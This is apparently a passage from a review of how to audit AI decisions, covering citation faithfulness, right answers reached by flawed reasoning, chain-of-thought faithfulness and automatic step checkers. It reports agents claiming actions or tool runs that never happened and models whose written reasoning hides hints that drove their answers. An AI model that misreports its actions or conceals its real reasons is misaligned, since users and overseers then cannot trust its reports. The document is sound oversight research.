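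*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may remember "Berlin" from training and then look for a document that agrees, which the paper calls *post-rationalisation*. The citation would be correct but not faithful, and it would look exactly like one from a model that had read the answer in the document.

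To test for unfaithful citations, researchers had Cohere's Command R+ answer questions from five retrieved documents. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, added it to a different document, and ran the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated page doesn't support any claim about penguins, so a model that cites the page is probably just matching words. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. These figures show how easily the researchers could attract a citation, but they don't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

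Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted phrase. The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. The model cited all of these documents before the change and 79–90% of them after it. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55% may include citations that the documents would have received anyway.

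When Khan and Bhuyan added the phrase to relevant documents that the model hadn't cited, the model then cited them in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

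Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in the cartoon's summary, a model that cites it may simply be obeying the instruction to answer from the passages. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains the result.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether models used the retrieved passages. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one everywhere it appeared in the passages, then asked the question again. A model that gave the false version had relied on the passages, while one that gave the original had relied on memory. For instance, when they changed the passages to date the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, one model still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages.

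Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of such claims came from memory. The four larger models put a citation on 89–100% of the claims from memory, about as often as on claims from the passages. An earlier version of the test left dates visible to the model in passage titles such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut one model's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rate also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For the same model, it was 4.6% when the dates differed by 2–5 years and 16.3% when they differed by 120–200 years. Rejecting a date that is two centuries off is reasonable, so the smaller changes give a better estimate of how often a model ignores its documents.

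Abbas and colleagues found that software for checking whether a passage supports a claim couldn't distinguish between claims a model took from the passage and claims it made from memory. They argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. This is a good argument about ordinary documents, but the altered passages in the experiment gave a different date from the answer, which a careful reader would have noticed. The result therefore also shows a weakness in the checking software.

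A model may follow a document even when it can answer correctly from memory, so testing its memory alone doesn't show where an answer came from. One of the models could give the right value without any documents for 220 of its claims, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. An investigator with a good log can apply the same test to a single disputed answer by changing the relevant fact in the logged document and rerunning the model several times. A change in the answer shows that the model depends on the document. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used its memory, or it may have read the new fact and rejected it.

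van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied activations from one run into the other. When the question was about the capital of Uganda, copying the activations for "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, even though the question had the same wording in both runs. They conclude that the model decides to cite largely by matching names between the document and the question, in a process that can run alongside the one that produces the answer. The evidence comes from one fairly small model and mostly from questions about single facts.

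A faithful citation doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In the loan case, every logged document is correct, but the model could have relied on the policy throughout and still misapplied the policy's rule on short debts.

### Claims about tools that never ran

Logs are most useful when a model misreports its own actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to send a new employee a welcome email with the staff handbook attached. It wrote in the email that the handbook was attached, but the logged tool call contained no attachment. Another agent told its user that a flight booking was complete and added the flights to the user's calendar as "confirmed", although it had never verified the booking.

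In 0–42.5% of runs, depending on the model, Gurram found that agents reported tool results when no tool had run. Most of the 13 models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The problem was largely caused by the software, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, then accepted the answer without running the call. An investigator who read only the model's text would see a properly written request followed by a plausible result. The error can be detected because the log has no entry from the tool.

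In April 2025 the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, about a reasoning model from OpenAI. In Transluce's tests o3 had no tool for running code, but it repeatedly claimed to have run code, including on a laptop of its own. A log of tool calls would refute such a claim because it would contain no calls. The released version can run Python and browse the web, according to OpenAI's system card (2025). The log matters even more for that version, because a user can't tell from the answer alone whether it ran the code.

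Transluce offered several hypotheses about the cause. Training that rewards correct answers may give a model little reason to admit that it can't do something. A model that had tools during most of its training may behave as if it still has them when someone switches them off. The software also discarded o3's reasoning between turns, so when a user asked how o3 had reached an earlier answer, the model may have made up a plausible account. This last hypothesis fits the stories o3 told under questioning better than it fits a false claim in a first answer, when the reasoning was still available. A reader can't tell from the log which explanation is right, because under each of them it would show an answer that claims to have run code but no tool call.

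## What checking the final answer reveals and misses

The basic case for checking a model's outputs and ignoring its reasoning is that its mistakes reach people through its answers and actions. If o3 claims to have run code that it never ran but reports the right number, a user who needed only the number has lost nothing. Similarly, a miscount halfway through a reasoning trace doesn't hurt a loan applicant if the bank still makes the right decision.

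### Where an answer check works well

Some answers are hard to find but easy to test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) describe a model asked to find six consecutive prime numbers whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, looked for primes nearby, and multiplied them in groups of six until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a failure because the model searched for the answer instead of deriving it with number theory. But every whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the match proves that the answer is right, and anyone who needed the primes could use them without reading the trace.

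Reviewers also agree more often about answers than about arguments. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Physicists reviewed most of the 237 traces, and two language models separately reviewed all of them. Where both reviews covered a trace, they agreed 95.6% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 79.3% on whether the trace contained an error. When both named a first faulty step, they chose the same one about half the time.

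In the final labels, 83 traces had a wrong answer, 24 had a right answer but an error somewhere in the reasoning, and 130 had no error. A program that only compared answers would flag the 83 traces with wrong answers, or 78% of the 107 traces with errors, and miss the other 24. It would flag none of the 130 traces without errors. The average of its success rates on traces with and without errors is 89%, compared with 84% for the best of eight models that read the traces without knowing the right answer.

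### When the answer key is wrong

That program needs correct answers to compare with, and published ones can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions while choosing their set and judged the official answers to 16 of them to be incorrect or to make no physical sense.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that faulty answer keys and graders can make a model look much worse than it is. On three tests drawn from public sources, physicists examined 152 cases in which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. They blamed the test or the grader in 148 cases and the model in four. In one problem, about a rope around three balls of weight P, the model gave the tension as P/(3√6). The key had the equivalent √6P/18, but the grader compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit. Because the physicists looked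 only at rejected answers, they couldn't find wrong answers that the graders had accepted.

A bank has no answer key for a new loan application, so someone has to work out the decision again to check it. Reworking a debt ratio takes a minute, but reworking the answer to a scientific question could take weeks.

### How often a right answer hides a wrong argument

Researchers' estimates of how often models get the right answer from a faulty argument range from about 1% to 100%. Much of the difference comes from what they count as faulty.

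Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on school maths, science questions, and questions that combine facts from several articles. Other language models scored each step of a trace as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and Advani called a trace flawed if its average was below 0.8. One wrong step therefore makes a four-step trace flawed, while a ten-step trace can pass with two. The trace was flawed for 50% of Mistral's right answers, 55% of Llama's and 69% of Qwen's. In Advani's example, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2, which should give 16, but writes 12, the right answer. The two mistakes cancel out, as in one version of the loan case.

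Yeadon and colleagues found at least one false statement in 24 of the 154 traces with a right answer (16%). Most of these traces still contained a valid argument for the answer. Eight had errors in an approach that the model abandoned or a passage that it later corrected, seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation slips that didn't affect the answer. Only two traces, about 1% of the 154, lacked a valid argument. One of these was about fitting a mute to the bridge of a violin, and part of the question was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The answer was still right because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

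Competition maths has a stricter standard, since contestants usually have to prove their answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had graduate students with competition experience mark solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Of 117 right answers, 58 had sound reasoning throughout. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had fully sound reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a similar result by Mahdavi and colleagues, who examined solutions to 455 problems shortlisted for the Olympiad. When the final answer was right, the full solution was right 12.5% of the time for o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and never for o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0.

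These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. The studies also used different marking rules. Guo and colleagues failed a solution if it had a logical gap or guessed a general rule from a few examples, whereas Yeadon and colleagues didn't count a plausible claim as an error just because the model hadn't proved it.

Ren and colleagues use a third definition. They check whether the model replaced the step the problem was designed to test with a shortcut, such as a numerical search, a remembered formula or a guess. A solution can use such a shortcut even if every statement in it is true. One model that guessed wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing an answer. Across eleven models tested on hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry, the share of right answers that used a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

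GPT-4.1 was also the least accurate of the eleven models, but more capable models don't always reason more soundly. GPT-5.5 was slightly more accurate than Gemini and used shortcuts in 21% of its right answers. In Advani's tests, Qwen had the most flawed traces despite being relatively strong, perhaps because it wrote longer ones.

### How a bad argument reaches a right answer

A model may already have the answer before it reasons. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) is about reasoning traces that jump to the right answer from steps that don't support it. In one experiment, the researchers made models answer without writing any reasoning and collected the 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33–73% of problems, depending on the test. They included it for 83% of problems where the model had made such a jump, compared with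 63% of those where its reasoning was flawed in some other way. This fits the idea that the model remembered the answer, though an answer can also be easy to guess.

The question's format also affects what a check of the final answer misses. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes models that calculated a slightly wrong number on a multiple-choice question but still picked the right option because it was the closest. On true-or-false questions, some models guessed correctly first and wrote faulty reasoning afterwards.

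Ren and colleagues found shortcuts more often in solutions to harder problems. Shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions for easy textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often right answers come with invalid traces as problems get longer, using word problems that a program can check step by step. They trained small models (124 million parameters) only on correct solutions of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

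A problem used by Puduppully and colleagues shows how a wrong step can go unnoticed. Each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A model that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands gets the same total. In about half of the invalid traces on the longest problems, a reader could find a fault only by comparing the trace with the problem. Lucky answers are also more likely here than in most maths, because the arithmetic wraps around at 23, so only 23 answers are possible. Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to frontier models.

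### Who decides that a step is wrong

A program can check the manatee problems exactly, but most of the other figures depend on someone's judgment, often a language model's. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a panel of four models read 1,920 attempts by the model Nemotron 3 Super at the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American maths competition. The panel found at least a minor defect in 505 of the 1,536 attempts with a right answer (33%) and in 372 of the 384 with a wrong one (97%). It found an average of 0.17 "fatal" defects per attempt with a right answer and 2.31 per attempt with a wrong one.

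When a trace has a defect rated fatal but still reaches the right answer, the model may have recovered from the mistake, which is plausible in traces of about 150 steps, or the panel may have been wrong. Wang and colleagues haven't tested the panel's severity ratings against human ones.

| Study | Models that answered | Who judged the reasoning | Right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Three small models | Three language models | 50–69% |
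| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | Maths graduate students | 50% |
| Ren and colleagues | Eleven, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5 | Three language models, tested against experts | 8–44% |
| Wang and colleagues | Nemotron 3 Super | Four language models | 33% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Three frontier models | Physicists and language models; the lead author settled disputes | 16% with any error; 1% without a valid argument |
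| Puduppully and colleagues | Very small models | A program | 0.5–32%, rising with length |

Ren and colleagues compared their judges with experts on 300 solutions. The judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their percentages are minimums, but this holds only if shortcuts are common. If 10% of a model's right answers used a shortcut, judges with these error rates would flag about 21% of those answers, mostly by mistake. The judges flagged very few solutions to easy problems, so their error rates must vary with the material. The percentages could be too high for some models and too low for others.

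Yeadon and colleagues provide the best evidence on current frontier models, because people with expertise in physics located many of the errors and assessed how each one affected the argument. The study has only 24 such traces, too few to give a precise rate, but it suggests that a completely invalid argument for a right answer is much rarer than the larger figures imply, at least in physics problems with a definite answer.

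### When the path matters anyway

A method that gives the right answer once may fail on the next case. The model's argument about the violin would give the wrong answer for any change that lowered the amplitude but raised the frequency.

Puduppully and colleagues trained some models on problems paired with traces from other problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, but they correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, including nearly all of those with up to four. On problems with 20 to 23 operations, their accuracy was below 20%, hardly better than always answering zero, while a model trained on valid traces got 58–83%. Someone who checked only the answers to very short problems would have seen almost no difference between the two kinds of model.

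Developers also reuse traces to train other models. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, warn that a trace with a right answer can pass its faulty steps on to the next model, or into a dataset of worked solutions. They found that giving four models the correct answer in advance did not consistently improve their reasoning. A developer who keeps only traces with right answers therefore still has to check them for bad steps.

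Sometimes a person is owed the reasons as well as the decision. Suppose another applicant at the bank earns 5,000 a month. She pays 2,100 on long-term debts and 450 on a car loan with 8 payments left. The limit is 2,000, so the bank should refuse her. The model does refuse her, which would pass any answer check, but it wrongly counts the car loan and reaches a total of 2,550. If the bank writes its letter from the trace, it will tell her that she is 550 over the limit, when she is 100 over. She might then pay off the car loan, which wouldn't bring her under the limit.

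The argument behind an answer matters most when nobody can check the answer itself, as with an open research question. One option is to instruct the model not to guess. Ren and colleagues told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem if they couldn't solve it rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the problems and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

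Reading the argument can also help someone decide how far to trust an answer. In the AIME results, the panel found no defect above neutral in 1,043 traces, and only 12 of those (about 1%) had a wrong answer, compared with 20% of all traces. A defect was much weaker evidence of a wrong answer, since more than half of the 877 traces with one still reached the right answer.

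## How far written reasoning shows what the model computed

The panel that read the AIME attempts could judge whether a model's steps were sound, but not whether the model had used them to reach its answer. An investigator also needs to know how closely the written steps match the computation that produced the answer.

### Three properties of a trace

A trace can have valid steps, agree with the answer, or be faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. Any one of these can hold without the other two. For example, the first loan applicant's payments are 32% of her income if the model correctly leaves out the car loan and 41% if it doesn't.

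Suppose the model refuses her because of her postcode, which is never mentioned in its trace. If the trace correctly reaches 32%, its steps are valid but contradict the refusal. If the trace includes the car loan and reaches 41%, it is consistent with the refusal, but it contains an invalid step and still omits the real reason.

Now suppose the postcode plays no part. The model adds up the debts as its trace describes, wrongly counts the car loan, arrives at 41%, and gives "refuse" a probability of 95%. The software happens to draw "approve" from the other 5%. The trace faithfully describes the model's calculation, even though one step is invalid and the answer contradicts the trace.

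A reader with the policy, the trace and the answer can check the first two properties. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment, which depends on what might be wrong. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three possibilities. The model may compute an answer first and then write a justification, which researchers can test for by adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words reveal little about that computation. Researchers test for this by altering or removing steps. Or the exact wording may matter in a way that no reader would notice, in which case rewording the trace should make the answers worse. Davies and Bearman found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes results for a full set of such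 tests.

### Tests with planted hints

In 2025, Anthropic gave multiple-choice questions to two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and added hints about the answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor had chosen option A, and another put the answer in fake metadata. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. The researchers first checked that the models were using the hints, then counted how often their written reasoning mentioned them. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

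In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. One question asked what increases cancer risk. The hint pointed to fish, and the model wrote a long argument for that answer.

Both models are well over a year old, and later results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that Young found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9% across 12 models with published weights. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did.

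Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If other models behave the same way, an average over all hints understates how useful traces are for finding mistakes, because investigators most want to see harmful influences.

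In a 2025 study of the circuits inside one of its models, Anthropic found that the model added two numbers by one method but described another. Both methods give the same sum, so checking the description alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

### Unfaithful reasoning without hints

Few prompts in ordinary use contain hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful traces in prompts without them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which the second question reverses the first, so exactly one answer in each pair should be "yes". For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river.

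When asked whether India is south of Argentina, the model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether Argentina is south of India, it should have answered "yes" based on the same facts, but it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of those, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs of questions, models changed the facts, for example by giving the same film two different release dates.

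Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 models each question ten times. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Yet R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually left Anthropic's hints out of their written reasoning, so a faithfulness score depends heavily on the test.

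When Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude a much larger reasoning budget, its rate of unfaithful reasoning rose slightly. It made up reasons to answer "yes" or "no" to some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

They attribute this to the models leaning towards an answer first and then arguing for it. They acknowledge that reversing the question might instead change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts might then lead to the answer. In that case the trace could be faithful but wrong. They found evidence against this alternative, because the activations already partly encoded the lean before the model had written any reasoning, but they don't claim to have settled which explanation is right.

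### Whether explanations predict behaviour

Tests that look for omissions can't show how much useful information a trace contains. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore asked whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. One model might judge from a patient's details whether he has heart disease, and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first would say about a patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

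NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of a predictor's errors that explanations remove. If the predictor is right 75% of the time without explanations and 82% with them, the NSG is 0.07/0.25, or 28%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's own explanation seems to contain information that other models can't supply. Most of the tests used explanations written for the user, but tests using reasoning traces led to the same conclusions.

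Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, and about 6–9% of those from the larger commercial models, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women.

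On questions about income, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed between the two cases, but not when their sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues think this suggests that models mostly struggle to explain how they use the most relevant facts, rather than that they hide social bias. All the cases came from tabular data and had two possible answers, so the scores provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning.

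*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a subtler failure in Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. Some reasoning traces left out an important part of the decision, so a reader couldn't have predicted the model's choice from them, even though they contained no false claims about the model's reasons.

Findings on the newest models are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic's latest system cards still record unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in the company's more powerful models. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

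### Tasks that need written steps

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every omission in the hint experiments as a sign of unfaithfulness. This assumes that a network's computation could be written out in full as an orderly sequence of steps. A trace may leave out one influence and still describe others accurately.

Hints are also a hard case for traces because a model can copy an answer without writing anything. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model may have to mention its real reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that a trace can be informative when a task is too hard to do without writing the steps down.

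Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before producing the next token. If a calculation needs more, the model can write down an intermediate result, which becomes input for the next pass. When the model can't solve a problem without these written results, they are part of the computation, and an error in one is likely to affect the answer.

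This is a good argument, but a model might need the extra passes of a long trace and still write text that reveals little about what it does in them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an experiment in which researchers corrupted individual steps and found that steps beyond roughly the first 70–85% of the trace no longer influenced the answer.

Training a model to rely on its written reasoning has also had mixed results. When Anthropic trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, it at first mentioned hints substantially more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a later study in which training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10–14 points while accuracy held steady.

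The argument gives the bank limited assurance. A large model may be able to add three debts and divide by an income without writing anything, so the trace might not have determined the decision. A trace for a long proof is more likely to contain steps the model needed.

### Finding a mistake and explaining a decision

An investigator can often find a mistake without knowing whether the trace is faithful. If the trace counts the car loan, that step breaks the policy, and staff can redo the sum and correct the decision. In Anthropic's example, a doctor who read the argument that fish increases cancer risk could reject it without knowing about the hint.

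Showing that the bad step caused the refusal is harder. The investigator has to correct the step, let the model continue from that point, and repeat this several times because token sampling is random. If the model refuses the applicant in 19 of 20 continuations from the original text but only 1 of 20 after the correction, the step very probably affected the decision. If it still refuses in 19 after the correction, something else caused the refusals.

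A trace without errors is weaker evidence of what the model computed. The model that refused the applicant because of her postcode might write a correct calculation for another applicant whose debts were over the limit, even though that applicant's postcode might also have been enough for a refusal. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this.

If the bank tells an applicant why it refused her, the stated reason has to be the one that made the difference, not just a plausible one. Researchers often assume that a reasoning trace gives the real reason. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI. The evidence from hints and reversed questions doesn't support that assumption for a single decision. The bank would have better evidence if it tested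 the reason, for example by removing the car loan from the application and seeing whether the model approves.

### What a deployer can see

All of this assumes that the deployer has the full trace, but some providers supply only a summary or nothing. Yu and colleagues point out that a summary can help someone check an answer but can't show what happened in the steps it leaves out. For example, a summary of the loan trace might read "added the applicant's monthly debts and compared the total with the limit", which is accurate but doesn't show the mistake.

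OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, which covers models up to GPT-5.5, states that the company doesn't expose raw reasoning tokens. Developers receive a summary of the reasoning only if they request one. OpenAI has published the weights of another model, gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how hosts can return that model's full reasoning. It also notes that OpenAI's own hosted models don't offer this.

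Anthropic now shows developers less of its models' reasoning than it once did. According to *Extended thinking*, an older version of its documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary and developers could get the full text only in rare cases, through the sales team. The current guide, *Thinking*, states that no display setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summaries, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return an empty field unless the developer asks for a summary. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer can't read this copy but can store it and send it back so that the model can continue a conversation.

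Developers can turn on summaries of Gemini's "raw thoughts", but a summary may still be missing. Google's Japanese-language guide *Gemini の思考* tells developers to write code that can handle an empty summary.

Davies and Bearman mention two reasons for providers to withhold reasoning traces. Competitors could use the traces to train their own models, and a trace may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They propose giving access to qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and governments. As a precedent, developers shared raw traces from their internal models for a pilot assessment by METR.

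When a loan is disputed, a bank that uses a hosted model with the default settings may find no reasoning in its log, and it can't request a summary of a run that has already finished. If the bank turns summaries on, a second model writes them, and that model can make its own inference errors. To correct one step and let the original model continue from there, the bank needs the full trace and control over the model's input, which in practice suggests using a model with published weights.

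### Reasoning without text

A model can also reason over several steps without writing any of them down. While it reasons, a *latent reasoning model* feeds the last layer's numbers straight back in as the next input instead of picking a token after each pass. These numbers can carry far more information than a single word, and the model needs fewer passes, but there is no written reasoning to read.

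Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two latent reasoning methods, Coconut and CODI, in models with up to about a billion parameters. On school arithmetic, CODI was nearly as accurate as written reasoning. A small Llama model solved 56.0% of the problems using 13 tokens with CODI, compared with 59.4% using 30 tokens when it wrote out its steps.

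Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined what the hidden steps contained by comparing each list of numbers with the vocabulary, as if the model were about to pick a token, and looking at the ten best matches. One problem was to find how long someone spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The matches included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two partial results and the answer. When the models answered correctly, such a search could recover the expected solution in up to 65–93% of cases.

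An investigator usually has no expected solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also generated candidate steps and tested each by changing the problem and checking that the decoded numbers changed as predicted. This produced a verified trace for most right answers but only a minority of wrong ones. The method therefore fails most often on the runs an investigator would want to examine, although the failure can be a sign that the answer may be wrong.

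Both methods train models on written solutions, which may make the models' hidden steps easier to decode than those of a model trained another way. Davies and Bearman note that no developer has confirmed using latent reasoning in a frontier model. They add that it could make models cheaper and more capable, which gives developers a reason to try it.

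## Automatic checks on reasoning steps and internal activations

Even if the bank gets the full trace of every loan decision, its staff can't read 10,000 traces a day. They need software that picks out the traces most likely to contain a mistake. The software can check the written steps or, if the bank runs the model itself, read the activations.

### Trained checkers and model judges

A *step checker* judges individual steps of a trace. Developers train one kind, the *process reward model*, on steps labelled right or wrong. It reads the problem and the trace up to a given step, then outputs a probability that the step is right. People can label the steps, but this is slow. Or a model can finish the solution many times from each step, and the developer counts how often it reaches the right answer. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) points out that labels made this way are noisy.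 For example, a model may recover from a bad step, which makes the step look good.

*ProcessBench* (2024) gave researchers a common test for step checkers. It contains 3,400 solutions to maths problems, and people have marked the first wrong step in each faulty one. The checker has to name that step, or report that the solution has no errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) sets out the score, which combines the accuracy on faulty solutions (a) with the accuracy on sound ones (b):

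F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A checker with accuracies of 60% and 90% scores 72%. One that passes every solution scores zero, because it never finds an error.

Trained checkers did badly on problems harder than those they had learned from. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), they often did worse than general language models that researchers had asked to criticise each step. Gull and colleagues cite evidence that these checkers also transfer poorly from maths to other subjects. A developer can train a checker for a new subject. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports one trained for reasoning about computer code, which classified 77% of steps correctly.

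Recent tests use longer solutions. Wang and colleagues, whose panel of models read the AIME attempts, also tested model judges on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems. The score has the same form as before, but a is now the share of wrong steps that the judge catches and b is the share of correct steps that it accepts. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. In the original Hard2Verify paper, the best process reward models scored only 35 to 60. Opus was right 82% of the time when it flagged a step as wrong, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

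Several weaker judges can do better than one strong one. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a fairly cheap model with published weights, judge each solution independently and then debate their findings. The same model also acted as moderator, but was given only the discussion, not the solution. Together the copies scored 82.3, 13 points more than the best of them alone. The whole test cost about $12, compared with $79 for Opus alone.

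Most of the gain came from pooling the judges' findings, since each caught errors the others missed. Majority voting was much less effective, catching only 38–63% of the wrong steps across the panels, because judges rarely picked exactly the same step. On DeltaBench, which covers science, code and general reasoning as well as maths, the three copies scored 61.5 and Opus 58.4. The bank therefore shouldn't expect the Hard2Verify scores to hold for loan applications.

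These tests also contain far more errors than ordinary traces do. About 42% of the steps in Hard2Verify are wrong. On that test, Wang and colleagues' best panel flagged 87% of the wrong steps and about 18% of the right ones, so 78% of its flags were correct. If only one step in 100 were wrong, a panel with the same two rates would be correct in about 5% of its flags. In practice the rates change with the material. On the AIME traces, a different panel flagged only 3% of all steps, so it can't have flagged 18% of the right ones.

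Wang and colleagues tested whether a judge's comments help a model correct itself by having the model retry the 877 flagged AIME attempts, 505 of which (57.6%) already had the right answer. When the model was told only which steps the panel had flagged, 71.2% of the new answers were right. When it also received a description of each defect and its severity, 76.2% were right. Retrying alone may explain some of the improvement over the first attempt, but the last five points came from the descriptions and severity ratings. With these fuller comments, 18 of the 505 originally right answers became wrong.

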